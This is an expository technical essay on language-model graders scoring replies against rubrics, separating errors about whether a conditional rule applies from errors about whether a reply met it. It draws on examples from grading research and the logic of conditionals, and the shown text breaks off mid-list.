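# Two kinds of error in language-model grading: whether a rule applies and whether it was met

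## Graders, conditional rules and rewards

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text in answer to a prompt. A computer can check some of that text, such as a sum or code that comes with tests, but most of it, such as a reply to a worried patient, has no such check. People who could judge it are slow and expensive, so developers often use a second language model instead. Because "is this reply good?" is a vague question for any judge, they break it into a list of specific statements, each of which a reply either satisfies or does not.

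The list is a rubric, and each statement on it is a criterion, or rule. The grader is the model that reads the prompt, the reply and a criterion, and returns a verdict. Each criterion also has a weight, a number for how much it matters.

This works well enough for a criterion like "the reply is in French", but less well for one that begins with "if", because the grader has to decide whether the rule applies and, if it does, whether the reply followed it.

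### From verdicts to a score

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical rubric. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) should receive in the first four hours. Applying the right formula earns 5 points, and so does recommending about 150 milliequivalents. Explaining why doctors give only part of the calculated dose at first earns 4. Showing the calculation step by step and using the patient's data accurately earn 3 each, and interpreting one of his blood values earns 2. A seventh criterion, weighted −1, describes a mistake, which is failing to mention the danger of correcting the acidity too quickly.

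The six positive weights add up to 22. Suppose a reply does everything well but never explains the partial dose and skips the blood value. It collects 16 of the 22 points and scores 0.73. If it also makes the listed mistake, it falls to 15 of 22, or 0.68. In general, with a verdict *v* of 1 for a met criterion and 0 for an unmet one, and a weight *w* for each of *k* criteria:

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / (points available)

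For a criterion with a negative weight, "met" is bad news: it means the grader found the mistake.

Developers differ over what to count as the points available. Some add up all the weights, as in the formula Gunjal and colleagues give, or choose weights that add up to 1, as in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026). If some weights are negative, adding them all up makes the total too small. In the bicarbonate rubric the total would be 21, and a flawless reply would score 22/21. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source grading toolkit, divide by the sum of the positive weights alone and limit the result to the range from 0 to 1. If a rubric contains only penalties, their score starts at 1 and falls with each mistake the grader finds. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) also divides by the sum of the positive weights alone. Of its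 3,934 criteria, 415 have negative weights, which count towards the points earned but not the points available.

Gunjal and colleagues got around the problem in their own training runs by turning mistakes into virtues. "The response avoids misinformation" is a criterion a good reply meets, so it can carry a positive weight. They gave such criteria 0.9, next to 1.0 for essential points, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. (*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) names Gunjal and colleagues among those who typically weight every criterion equally, which fits only the variant in which they applied one generic checklist to every prompt.)

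Graders can give partial credit. The council paper's grader scores each criterion from 0 to 4, so a reply that scores 4 and 2 on criteria weighted 10 and 5 gets 50 of a possible 60 points. Another option is to use the grader's probability that the reply meets the criterion. But according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), confident graders give probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the method becomes more like plain counting, which leaves many replies tied.

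In the simple formula, the developers fix the points available before the grader sees any reply. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research assistants, states that its total includes the weights of unmet criteria. A conditional rule that doesn't apply to a particular reply therefore still counts toward the denominator unless someone removes it.

### From a score to a training reward

Developers use these scores to compare models, and increasingly to train them. In reinforcement learning a model produces replies, each reply receives a number called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-reward replies become more likely. Gunjal and colleagues had a small model write 16 replies to every prompt and GPT-4o-mini grade them. The update rule was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not use the raw reward. It compares each reply with the others written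 for the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

A positive advantage makes similar replies more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. A score of 0.7 can therefore give a positive or negative advantage, depending on the other scores in the group. A criterion on which every reply in the group gets the same verdict does not distinguish between them.

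On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains of up to 31% over training on a single overall rating. The best results came from having the grader read the whole rubric and return one mark from 1 to 10. That may well be the better training signal, but it gives no separate verdict on each criterion, so a misjudged criterion can't be identified from the mark.

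Any such reward also reflects the judgments of one particular grader. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model with their toolkit's score as the reward, and the model's average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. When a different grader scored fresh replies, the gain was 0.023, which could be due to chance.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient with a new stent who asks how often to have follow-up visits and whether that depends on the region. One rubric criterion requires the reply to ask where the patient lives. The reply only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader awards the points anyway. Fan and Yoon show that correcting one such award can flip the sign of a reply's advantage, so that training discourages a reply it would otherwise have encouraged.

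### Conditional rules and how common they are

In a conditional criterion, the condition (the "if" part) defines which cases the rule covers, and the requirement (the "then" part) defines what the reply must do in those cases. *Test, then Route* (2026) lists patterns from deployed prompts, including "If the request asks for medical advice, refuse; otherwise answer." Others send customers who mention a refund to the billing department, or flag an order whose total exceeds a limit.

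A rule's condition can depend on the model's reply as well as on the user's message. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) separates conditions on the input from conditions on the model's own output, as in "if the output exceeds 100 words, include the keyword paper". The bicarbonate rubric has an "if" of the second sort in its penalty for a reply that leaves out the risks of rapid correction "if only the full calculated bicarbonate amount is administered". A grader could take this to mean that the penalty applies only to replies recommending the full dose, or that the full dose creates the risk a reply should mention.

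The best-known figure for how common such rules are also comes from AgentIF. Qi and colleagues collected the standing instructions of 50 agents (language models set up to carry out tasks, often with software tools), 40 from public code repositories and 10 from industrial use. From these they built 707 test instructions containing 8,415 constraints, their word for single checkable rules. They report that conditional constraints make up approximately 42.6% "of real-world applications". The wording is loose, but it most naturally means a share of the constraints.

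Conditional rules probably make up a smaller share of the rules that are scored than of the rules that are written. Qi and colleagues leave a conditional rule out of the score when its condition does not hold. They publish each model's overall success rate and its rates on plain rules, conditional rules and rules that an example implies. The overall rate must be an average of the other three, weighted by how many rules of each type were scored. A split of roughly 80% plain, 10% conditional and 10% example-based reproduces the overall rate to within about half a point for all fifteen models. DeepSeek-R1 has rates of 56.1, 41.4 and 87.0 on the three types, which gives 57.7 against a published 57.9. If 42.6% of the written rules are conditional but only a tenth of the scored ones are, then roughly one conditional rule in seven applied on a given test instruction. This is a rough estimate, but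 it suggests that a conditional rule usually does not apply.

Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, turned the contributor guidelines of 12 open-source projects into 823 rules, each with a precondition for when it applies and a post-condition for what it requires. When coding agents worked on real tasks from those projects, only about a quarter of the rules applied. Many of the 823 rules contain no "if". "Keep the first line 71 characters or less" looks unconditional, but it concerns the summary line of a commit (a saved package of changes), so it doesn't apply if an agent makes no commit.

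How many conditional rules researchers find therefore depends on how hard they look for unstated conditions. Qi and colleagues prompted a language model to infer missing conditions and rewrite those rules with an explicit "if". *Prompts in the Wild* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2026) reports a far lower figure, with conditional instructions making up 2.9% of the instructions in 57,640 prompts from public code. It excludes agent prompts, where long lists of standing rules are found. It also assigns each instruction to one of 42 kinds, so a formatting rule with a condition may well have counted as formatting. The two figures are hard to compare, and neither is a complete count. The higher one is more relevant to long agent instructions, where people most often need a grader to check compliance rule by rule.

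### Graders with only two verdicts

Many graders can answer only yes or no. *Not All Criteria Matter*, *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* and *LifeSearch* define the verdict as 0 or 1, as do Gunjal and colleagues. The grading prompt in *RubricArmor* (2026), a method for generating rubrics, contains the instruction "Return PASS when the criterion is satisfied and FAIL otherwise". Its only instruction on conditional rules is "Apply conditions as written".

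That advice gives little guidance when the condition does not hold. In formal logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so any reply to a customer who never mentioned a refund satisfies a rule about refunds and gets a PASS. A grader that looks for the required content and doesn't find it will return FAIL. Both are defensible ways to apply the condition as written.

Rao and Callison-Burch provide a third verdict, CANNOT_ASSESS, which their prompt reserves for problems such as missing attachments and garbled text, with the note "use rarely". The prompt defines UNMET as the verdict when the thing the criterion describes is not present. A refund rule is easy to assess on a conversation without refunds, so CANNOT_ASSESS does not obviously cover that case.

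*Harness-IF* (2026), a test of coding agents, does have a third outcome, grading each rule as pass, fail or not applicable. Conditional logic is one of its seven families of rules. The checkers that Dang and colleagues built have the same three outcomes, but they are ordinary programs that use no language model during grading.

### An example to carry forward

Take a medical assistant and the following rule, with a weight of 5:

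*If the user describes signs of a medical emergency, the reply tells them to seek emergency care now.*

The rubric's other two criteria are that the reply addresses the symptom the user mentions (weight 3) and that it uses plain language (weight 2). The full rubric is worth 10 points.

In prompt A, a user describes crushing chest pain with sweating. In prompt B, another user has sore muscles after the gym. In prompt C, a third user reports "chest tightness" and gives no other detail. Each prompt gets two replies. The urgent reply tells the user to seek emergency care now, and the calm reply gives sensible-sounding advice about rest without mentioning emergency care. All six replies address the symptom and use plain language, so their scores can differ only on the emergency rule.

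| Prompt | Does the condition hold? | Urgent reply | Calm reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: crushing chest pain, sweating | Yes | Meets the requirement | Does not meet it |
| B: sore muscles after the gym | No | Rule does not apply | Rule does not apply |
| C: "chest tightness", no detail | Open to argument | Depends on the condition | Depends on the condition |

Prompt A is the easy case. The urgent reply scores 10 out of 10 points, or 1.0, and the calm one 5 out of 10, or 0.5. If these are the only two replies in the group, the average is 0.75. The urgent reply is above average and the calm one below, so training pushes the model toward the urgent reply, as doctors would want.

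For prompt B, the calm reply is better, and the emergency rule applies to neither reply. A grader limited to two verdicts must still choose one for that rule, and half of the points depend on its choice.

Prompt C is harder in another way. The text makes clear which of the two replies urges emergency care, but two careful readers could disagree about whether the user has described signs of an emergency. Chest tightness can come from a heart attack, asthma, anxiety or a strained muscle.

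## The two errors defined

A grader can misjudge whether the emergency rule applies or whether a reply met it. Anyone fixing the grader needs to know which error it is making, because a clearer definition of "emergency" won't help a grader that misreads replies.

### Two judgements, one verdict

For a given prompt, reply and rule, let *c* be 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Let *r* be 1 if the reply does what the requirement asks and 0 if it does not. The correct verdict follows from these two values:

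- *c* = 0: not applicable, whatever *r* is
- *c* = 1 and *r* = 1: met
- *c* = 1 and *r* = 0: not met

The grader has only its estimates of these two values, *ĉ* and *r̂*. An applicability error occurs when *ĉ* differs from *c*. Over-application means *ĉ* = 1 when *c* = 0, so the grader enforces a rule that does not cover the case. Under-application means *ĉ* = 0 when *c* = 1, so the grader sets aside a rule that covers the case.

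A fulfillment error occurs when the rule applies and the grader recognizes that it does (*c* = 1 and *ĉ* = 1) but gets *r* wrong. Marking an unmet rule as met is a false pass, and marking a met rule as unmet is a false fail.

Because applicability is checked first, every wrong verdict counts as exactly one type of error. Suppose a grader wrongly treats sore muscles as an emergency, then misreads the calm reply and marks the rule met. The grader has made two mistakes, but the verdict counts as over-application, since neither "met" nor "not met" would have been correct.

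The table sets the truth against the verdict for a grader with three verdicts, using prompts A and B from the running example.

| Truth | Verdict: not applicable | Verdict: met | Verdict: not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not applicable** (B: sore muscles, either reply) | Correct | **Over-application.** The grader takes muscle pain for an emergency and credits the urgent reply. | **Over-application.** The grader takes muscle pain for an emergency and faults the calm reply. |
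| **Met** (A: chest pain, urgent reply) | **Under-application.** The grader takes the chest pain for heartburn and gives the reply no credit for its advice. | Correct | **False fail.** The grader sees the emergency but faults the reply for not giving a number to call. |
| **Not met** (A: chest pain, calm reply) | **Under-application.** The grader takes the chest pain for heartburn and excuses the reply. | **False pass.** The grader sees the emergency but counts advice to rest as advice to get help. | Correct |

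Four of the six wrong cells are applicability errors and two are fulfillment errors, but these counts don't show how often graders make each kind. Both over-application cells come from the same mistake about the user's message, and the reply determines which cell the verdict falls in. The same is true of the two under-application cells.

A grader can mark an inapplicable rule "met" without misjudging whether the rule applies. It may correctly judge that sore muscles are not an emergency and still answer "met" because the reply broke no rule. This is a vacuous pass, and the grader's only fault is reporting the result by a different convention from the reference labels. Anyone who tests graders has to choose a convention before counting errors, or the over-application figure will include cases in which the grader judged the condition correctly.

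Using the table also requires knowing which row is correct. Whether the condition holds for prompt C is debatable, so a verdict of "not applicable" on the calm reply could be either correct or an under-application.

### What a met/not-met grader hides

Suppose a grader with only two verdicts marks its *ĉ* = 0 cases as met. If it wrongly marks the calm reply to prompt A as met, it may have recognised the emergency but judged the advice too generously, or it may have silently judged the rule irrelevant and never assessed the advice.

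The error rate does not separate the two. Let *u* be the share of truly unmet cases in which the grader wrongly judges the rule irrelevant, and *p* the share of the remaining cases in which it gives a false pass. Then:

share of unmet rules marked met = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *p*

A grader with *u* = 0.10 and *p* = 0.10 marks 19% of unmet rules as met. A grader with *u* = 0.19 that never gives a false pass has the same rate, as does one with *p* = 0.19 that never overlooks a condition. A developer who sees only the 19% can't tell whether to clarify the rule's condition or its requirement.

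Correct verdicts can be misleading too. The urgent reply to prompt A is marked "met" whether the grader recognised the emergency or missed it and passed the reply by default, so the grader's accuracy can overstate its understanding. If the grader instead marks irrelevant rules as not met, a wrong "not met" for the urgent reply may be either a false fail or an under-application.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples of graders' mistakes on research and coding tasks, where every verdict is either satisfied or unsatisfied. One rule requires a coding agent to read a file before editing it. The agent had just created the file, and the grader treated it as already known and marked the rule satisfied. The binary label doesn't show which error the grader made. It may have counted writing the file as reading it, which would be a false pass, or it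 may have decided, not unreasonably, that the rule was never meant for files the agent had just written, which would be an under-application.

Other examples in the same paper are plainly fulfillment errors. One rule required the agent to parameterize similar tests by writing one test that runs on many inputs instead of many near-copies. The rule clearly applied, but the grader, GPT-5.4, detected a few parameterized tests, missed the repetitive ones and passed the work.

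Asking the grader for a reason does not always show whether it checked the rule's condition. The verifier prompt in *Not All Criteria Matter* requests "one concise final justification" that agrees with the verdict, but does not require the justification to mention the condition. A grading prompt in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) includes a worked example very close to the emergency rule. The criterion is "tells the user to go to the hospital if unconscious", and the reply tells the user to stay at home. The example's answer is that the criterion is not met because the assistant did not tell the user to go to the hospital if unconscious. This explanation only repeats the criterion, so it fits equally well whether the grader took the rule to require the warning in every reply or took it to cover only unconscious patients and never checked whether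 the patient was unconscious.

Sometimes the output format discards information about whether a rule applied. In *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for errors by legal agents, the checklist marks some error types as not applicable to a given case. The judge is instructed to set "hit" to false for these, the same value it gives an error type that it looked for and did not find. A researcher can still recover the distinction from the checklist.

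A better remedy is to make the grader name the rule it is applying, because a bare "no violation" doesn't show whether the grader chose the wrong rule or misjudged the right one. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 318 simulated customer-service conversations for airlines, health care and insurance. For each of the agent's turns, the judge must identify the guideline that applies and then decide whether the agent violated it. The team manually reviewed 256 violations that GPT-5 had missed. In 180 of them (70.3%), the model had picked the wrong guideline or the wrong step of a workflow, usually because the agent's faulty behavior looked like a different step. In most of the others, it had accepted a poor substitute for the required action (41 cases) or overlooked important evidence (33), such as a missing request for a document.

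A judge that picks the wrong guideline makes two applicability errors, because it fails to apply the guideline that governs the turn and applies one that doesn't. Its verdict can still be correct. In one call, the assistant said a polite goodbye after the caller had asked for a human agent and been promised a transfer. GPT-5 correctly found no violation, but it judged the goodbye under the rule about transfers instead of the rule about ending calls.

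The 70.3% should not be generalized to other graders. Yang and colleagues deliberately searched for violations that an automatic judge missed, and their setup assigns exactly one governing guideline to every turn, so "no rule applies" is never the right answer. Their error types also do not exactly match the cells of the table. Their "ignored key evidence" category includes cases of over-application in which the judge penalized the agent for skipping a requirement that an earlier step had removed.

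Some graders record the condition separately from the start. *DoGBench* (2026), which tests agents on writing software documentation, calls a conditional criterion "triggered" when it applies and leaves untriggered ones out of the score. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) has a "covered" field, which is true only if the exact situation named in the criterion came up, or a close equivalent that preserves the same decision. Its policy guards against over-application by stating that "Thematic similarity is not coverage". If the situation did come up but the agent's response is missing or ambiguous, the judge answers "insufficient evidence". This is a fourth outcome, where *c* = 1 and *r* is unknown, and it should not be merged with "not applicable".

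### Errors that look similar

Four other problems produce wrong or odd scores on conditional rules, and it is easy to blame the grader's two judgements for them.

A rule can be written so badly that some replies have no correct verdict. Suppose the emergency rule required the reply to be "urgent, clear, kind and medically complete" as a single item. A reply that is urgent but unkind would then have no correct verdict. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) calls this a bundled criterion. It also lists subjective criteria, and criteria that demand a check without supplying an answer key or any limit on what to check. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) handles such defects with two separate judge calls on replies that a program has marked as failures. One call decides whether the failure was fair, and rejects it if the check contained a hidden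 requirement or the visible instruction was underspecified. The other call diagnoses what the replying model did wrong, but only if the failure was fair.

**A rule that should not be on the list.** Before anyone can judge a reply against a checklist, somebody has to draw the checklist up, and Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, a test of models that grade instruction-following, had people correct theirs first. Their guidelines list five kinds of error:

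- vague constraints, such as "your response must be correct"
- omissions, where the checklist lacks a constraint that the instructions contain
- expired constraints, which come from an earlier turn or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and no longer apply
- fabricated constraints, which appear nowhere in the instructions
- incorrect paraphrases, such as asking for an unordered list when the user wanted an ordered one

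Expired constraints are the closest to applicability errors. Suppose a user asks for answers in French and two turns later says that English is fine from now on, but "the reply is in French" stays on the checklist. A grader that fails an English reply has followed its checklist, and whoever left the item there made the applicability error. A grader with a not-applicable verdict could catch this, but only if it also reads the whole conversation and its instructions let it overrule the list. The human annotators in *IF-RewardBench* could choose only "Followed" or "Not Followed" once the checklist was settled, which left much of the judgement about applicability to the people who edited the list.

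Omitting a rule from the rubric has the opposite effect. If the emergency rule isn't on the rubric, no grader will penalize the calm reply to prompt A. The result is the same as under-application, except that the grader didn't cause it.

A grader can judge all three criteria of the medical rubric correctly and the total can still be wrong, for instance because the grader, or the program that collects its verdicts, leaves the points of an inapplicable rule in the denominator. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models have trouble with this combining step. Six models were given 500 conversations and a simplified set of 57 rules from OpenAI's model spec, which describes how its models should behave. A conversation breaks the rule set if it breaks any one rule. When a model judged every rule and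 then the whole set in one response, the overall verdict matched the individual ones almost perfectly.

When the same model judged each rule in a separate call instead of all 57 together, verdicts changed significantly for between 64.9% and 78.9% of the rules, depending on the model, and nearly always became stricter. In one conversation, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and the assistant replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when given all 57 rules.

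So the arithmetic is sound, but the judgement on a rule changes with the other rules presented alongside it. The reason for the change is again hidden, because Liao and colleagues let the models answer only "yes", "no" or "unsure" when asked whether a conversation violates a rule. The surrounding rules may have led a model to think that the advice rule did not cover melatonin, or that it did and the reply complied closely enough.

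The model that writes the reply can also misjudge whether a condition holds. Wen and colleagues include conditional instructions, such as one to introduce the *Mona Lisa* in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. The painting contains no animal, so a model that answers in English has misjudged the condition. A grader that then marks the language rule "not met" is correct, because the rule required Chinese.

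Likewise, the replying model may have answered prompt A calmly only because it took the chest pain for a strained muscle. That explains the failure but doesn't excuse it, because *c* depends on what the user described, not on how the replying model interpreted it. But if the reply confidently explains that the pain sounds muscular, a grader may accept the diagnosis and decide that the rule does not apply. The replying model's error has then caused an under-application by the grader, and both mistakes need fixing.

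### The same line elsewhere

Legal work routinely separates the two questions, because a court that finds a statute inapplicable never considers whether it was breached. *GoldCoin* (2024) makes the same separation for language models and HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records, with one task on whether HIPAA applies to a case and another on whether the conduct complied. The applicability task includes real court cases that concern privacy but fall outside HIPAA. Without them, a model that always answered "applies" would score perfectly.

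The distinction between whether a rule applies and whether it was met is clearest in formal logic. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) describes a simulated self-driving car that plans its route under a set of traffic rules. One rule requires the car to stop at a location if pedestrians are crossing there. The program derives a statement, *holds(r, i)*, for each rule *r* that applies at time step *i*, and checks the car's actions only against those rules. Pedestrians crossing elsewhere do not make the rule apply. The car receives a 3-point penalty at each step where the rule applies and the car does not comply, and no penalty when the rule does not apply.

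In their system, a rule can also fail to apply even when its own condition is satisfied, because some rules hold only "normally" and other rules can override them. For example, the car may normally proceed on a green light, but the rule against speeding takes priority over that permission. The *c* in the definitions above therefore has to cover exceptions and priorities as well as the text after "if". Given correct facts about the street, the program cannot get *holds* wrong. A language model that reads a user's description of chest pain has no such guarantee, and applicability errors arise because it must infer the facts from the description.

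In *Which Rules Matter Now?*, Nguy (2026) proposes separating routing, which finds the policies that may apply to an action, from adjudication, which decides whether the action complies. For example, if an employee wants to send two weeks of customer-support transcripts to an outside AI vendor, someone has to notice that the request involves procurement, privacy, security and AI governance before anyone can rule on it. Nguy would convert each body of policy and the proposed action into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Every policy whose similarity to the action reaches a set threshold would go forward to review.

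On this account, routing can fail in four ways. It can omit a policy that should have been checked, which corresponds to under-application, or include an irrelevant one, which corresponds to over-application. It can also replace a better match with a worse one, much as GPT-5 did in *CompliBench*, or abstain. Lowering the threshold can only add policies to the list, so it can reduce omissions but can also add irrelevant matches. If no policy reaches the threshold, the system must follow the institution's declared fallback procedure and must never treat the empty list as permission to act. A vacuous pass is the opposite policy, in which a rule that never comes up counts in the reply's favor.

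Nguy's division between routing and adjudication differs slightly from the division between *c* and *r*. Routing selects whole policies that might matter, and reviewers then resolve the conditions and exceptions of each rule. For example, a privacy policy could pass the threshold because the transcripts mention customers, and a reviewer could then find that its key clause covers only medical data. Adjudication therefore still includes part of the judgement about whether a rule applies. The paper proposes seven studies but reports no results, so there is no evidence yet that the method works.

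*CLAIMGATE* (2026), a system that checks spoken legal and medical claims, shows that the two kinds of error can be hard to tell apart even with the cases in hand. It divides its five serious legal errors into three where the system had the right rule but made the wrong comparison, and two where it applied the wrong rule. The alley case is clearly a comparison error, because the system accepted a claimed speed limit of 30 while quoting a text that sets it at 15. But in one of the two "wrong rule" cases, the system accepted the claim that police can't arrest someone over a seatbelt ticket based on *Atwater*, a Supreme Court decision about just such an arrest that holds the opposite. The system seems to have found the right authority and misread it, which would leave only one of the five errors as a clear mistake about which rule applies.

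## Whether the line between applying and being met can be drawn

The seatbelt case was hard to sort, but that could be the fault of one murky example. A logician could object more radically that there is only one kind of error to begin with. The argument has four steps:

1. "If A, then B" means the same as "not A, or B".
2. When A is false, the whole statement is therefore true, whatever the facts about B.
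3. A reply meets a rule if the rule is true of it, so every reply meets a rule whose condition fails.
4. A grader that misjudges the condition has therefore misjudged whether the reply met the whole rule, which makes every applicability error a fulfillment error.

On this view, the emergency rule requires only that either the user describes no signs of an emergency or the reply tells them to seek care now. Both replies about sore muscles meet it. "Not applicable" would name one way of meeting a rule, and a vacuous pass would be an ordinary correct verdict.

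### Whether a false condition makes a conditional true

Logic textbooks read "if A, B" as "not A, or B", which logicians call the material conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives a good argument for this reading. Suppose a bag holds two balls, *x* and *y*, and all anyone knows is that at least one of them is red. They can conclude that if *x* isn't red, *y* is. So the "or" statement seems to be enough to establish the "if" statement.

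The trouble starts when the condition is uncertain. How likely is it that if a die lands on an even number, it lands on six? Most people would answer one third, since six is one of three even numbers. On the material reading the answer is two thirds, because rolls of one, three and five also make the statement true. In general:

P(not A, or B) = P(not A) + P(A) × P(B given A)

Pass rates on conditional rules inflate in the same way. Suppose a model follows a rule in 40% of the cases it covers. If the rule covers half of all prompts and the prompts it doesn't cover count as passes, the pass rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 70%. If the rule covers one prompt in seven, the rough estimate for AgentIF's conditional rules, the pass rate is 91%, even though the model still follows the rule in only 40% of the cases it covers.

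The main rival view is that a conditional with a false condition is neither true nor false. *De Finettian Logics of Indicative Conditionals* (Égré, Rossi and Sprenger, 2019) quotes a 1936 definition by the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti, under which a conditional is true if both parts are true, false if the condition is true and the consequence false, and null if the condition is false. De Finetti had bets in mind. If someone bets that the match will be cancelled if it rains, and the day stays dry, nobody wins and the bettor gets the stake back.

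The logician Nuel Belnap reached a similar position in 1970 by asking what a speaker asserts. According to *Belnap 1970*, an entry in Linglib, a library that formalizes work on language, Belnap treats "if p then q" as an assertion of q on the condition p, and the speaker asserts nothing when p is false. Huitink defends Belnap's proposal and uses it to avoid a return to the material reading, which a proof seems to require of anyone who accepts some natural principles about nested conditionals.

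Psychologists came across the void reading by accident. In 1966 Peter Wason observed that people often call a conditional irrelevant when its condition is false, though the textbook answer is "true". Psychologists named this pattern the "defective" truth table because they assumed the textbook was right and the people were confused. In *The Psychology of Uncertainty and Three-Valued Truth Tables*, Baratgin, Politzer and colleagues (2018) argue that the pattern is coherent and close to de Finetti's. They showed 58 Japanese students pictures of chips and asked whether "If the chip is round, then it is red" was certainly true, certainly false or neither.

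The void pattern was the most common, at 37.9%, but it was not a majority. Another 22.4% treated "if" as "and", so that any chip that wasn't round made the sentence false. Only 3.4%, or two students, gave the textbook pattern. Most of the rest read "if" as "if and only if", in two versions. Applied to the sore muscles of prompt B, the patterns give these verdicts on the emergency rule:

| Reading of "if" | Share of students | Urgent reply | Calm reply |
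|---|---|---|---|
| Void when the condition is false | 37.9% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| "And" | 22.4% | Not met | Not met |
| "If and only if" | 15.5% | Not met | Met |
| "If and only if", void when both parts are false | 15.5% | Not met | Not applicable |
| Material conditional | 3.4% | Met | Met |

Added together, the rows imply that slightly more than half of the students would fault the urgent reply, and slightly more than half would call the rule not applicable to the calm one. The students were in one programming class and were judging colored chips, so the exact shares won't carry over to medical advice. But we shouldn't expect untrained annotators to share a convention for rules that don't apply. An annotator who marks the urgent reply "not met" may think the emergency rule applies to muscle pain (an applicability error), or may understand that it doesn't and infer that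 users with muscle pain should not get emergency advice.

Some psychologists also defend the rival view of "if". *People Like Logical Truth* presents both the void table and mental model theory, on which a conditional is false only when its condition is true and its consequence false. The premise that "if" means "not A, or B" is contested and matches few people's answers, but it isn't refuted. The objector can keep it, but still has to show that a rule was met whenever the conditional is true.

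### From a true statement to an obeyed rule

A rubric criterion is a statement about what a reply should do, which makes it closer to an instruction. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor tells a nurse, "If the patient is still alive in the morning, change the dressing," and the nurse smothers the patient. On the material reading, the order was to make it true that either the patient is not alive in the morning or the dressing has been changed, so the nurse has carried it out.

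A defender of the material reading can reply that every order tacitly rules out unreasonable ways of obeying it, such as murder. This reply works less well in the encyclopedia's milder case. Fred asks his head of department to see to it that he gives the Kant lectures if his appointment is extended. She agrees, then does everything she can to stop the extension. She has perhaps broken no promise, but it would be odd to say that she did what Fred asked. It is more natural to say that a request lapses when its condition fails. Someone without children who is asked on a form "If you have children, how many?" writes "not applicable", and no one thinks that "17" would also be correct.

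The objector has a point about the verdict "not broken". Tummala and Inclezan, whose simulated car incurs penalties only for rules that hold, define an action as compliant with a policy's obligations if it includes every action that is obligatory at that moment and none that the agent must avoid. If no obligation is in force, every action complies. This definition makes sense for an agent that needs to know whether it may proceed. A company that only wants a list of violations also loses nothing by marking an inapplicable refund rule "met".

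The material reading records only whether the reply broke the rule, while the void reading also records whether the rule was tested. A vacuous pass becomes misleading when someone takes it as evidence of how well a model follows the rule. The philosopher H. P. Grice, defending the material conditional, pointed out that true remarks can mislead. A standard example is telling someone who is looking at harmless mushrooms, "You won't eat those and live." The remark is true because the listener leaves them alone, but it wrongly suggests that the mushrooms are poisonous. A "met" on an untested rule is true but misleading in about the same way, so even someone who fully accepts the textbook "if" has reason to want a third verdict.

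*A Four-Valued Normative Intermediate Representation for ASP-Oriented Compliance Reasoning*, by Yang, Wu and Ji (2026), describes MONIR, a system that applies the void reading when it checks designs against technical standards. MONIR marks a rule "out" if its condition is false. It can mark a rule "fulfilled" or "violated" only if it has issued the rule, which requires evidence for the condition and no exemption. Listing only the violated rules still gives the weaker verdict, but no one can tell from a column of passes which ones were vacuous.

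De Finetti's conditional also has drawbacks. Égré and colleagues show that, depending on how logicians define a valid argument, it either validates no statements, supports unacceptable arguments or fails modus ponens, the step from "if A, then B" and A to B. These drawbacks matter much less for grading than for a theory of reasoning, because a grader applies a rule to a case and does not derive rules from other rules. The three-valued tables that Égré and colleagues compare also agree wherever the condition is plainly true or plainly false.

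Dropping an inapplicable rule from both the points earned and the points possible has the same effect as crediting it at the reply's average on the other rules. This is similar to a fair bet on a conditional, where the third value, used when the condition is false, is the price of the bet. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals*, a 2023 paper, identifies that price with the conditional probability. Suppose a calm reply to prompt B addresses the symptom (3 out of 3 points) but is full of jargon (0 out of 2). Dropping the 5-point emergency rule gives 3/5, or 0.6. A vacuous pass on that rule gives 8/10, or 0.8, which masks part of the penalty for jargon.

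### Why the errors stay separate

Suppose the objector wins every argument so far, and "met" really is the correct verdict whenever the condition fails. It still does not follow that every applicability error is a fulfillment error. The four applicability cells of the earlier three-by-three table come out as follows:

- The grader takes sore muscles for an emergency and sees the urgent reply. It answers "met", which is now correct.
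- The grader takes sore muscles for an emergency and sees the calm reply. It answers "not met", which is now a false fail.
- The grader takes crushing chest pain for heartburn and sees the urgent reply. It answers "met", since it thinks the rule lapsed, and this is correct.
- The grader takes crushing chest pain for heartburn and sees the calm reply. It answers "met", which is now a false pass.

Two errors are now classified differently, and two are no longer recorded. But the grader's handling of muscle pain is equally confused in both cases, and the reply in the first case happened not to expose the problem.

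"Not A, or B" also has two parts. A grader can be wrong about either, and the two mistakes still need different remedies. So the objection is correct about a grader's output when the only labels are "met" and "not met", but the two judgements behind that output are still separate.

### One rule in three wordings

A more serious problem for the line is that it seems to depend on grammar. The emergency rule has an "if", but a rubric writer could say the same thing without one:

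- **Conditional:** If the user describes signs of a medical emergency, the reply tells them to seek emergency care now.
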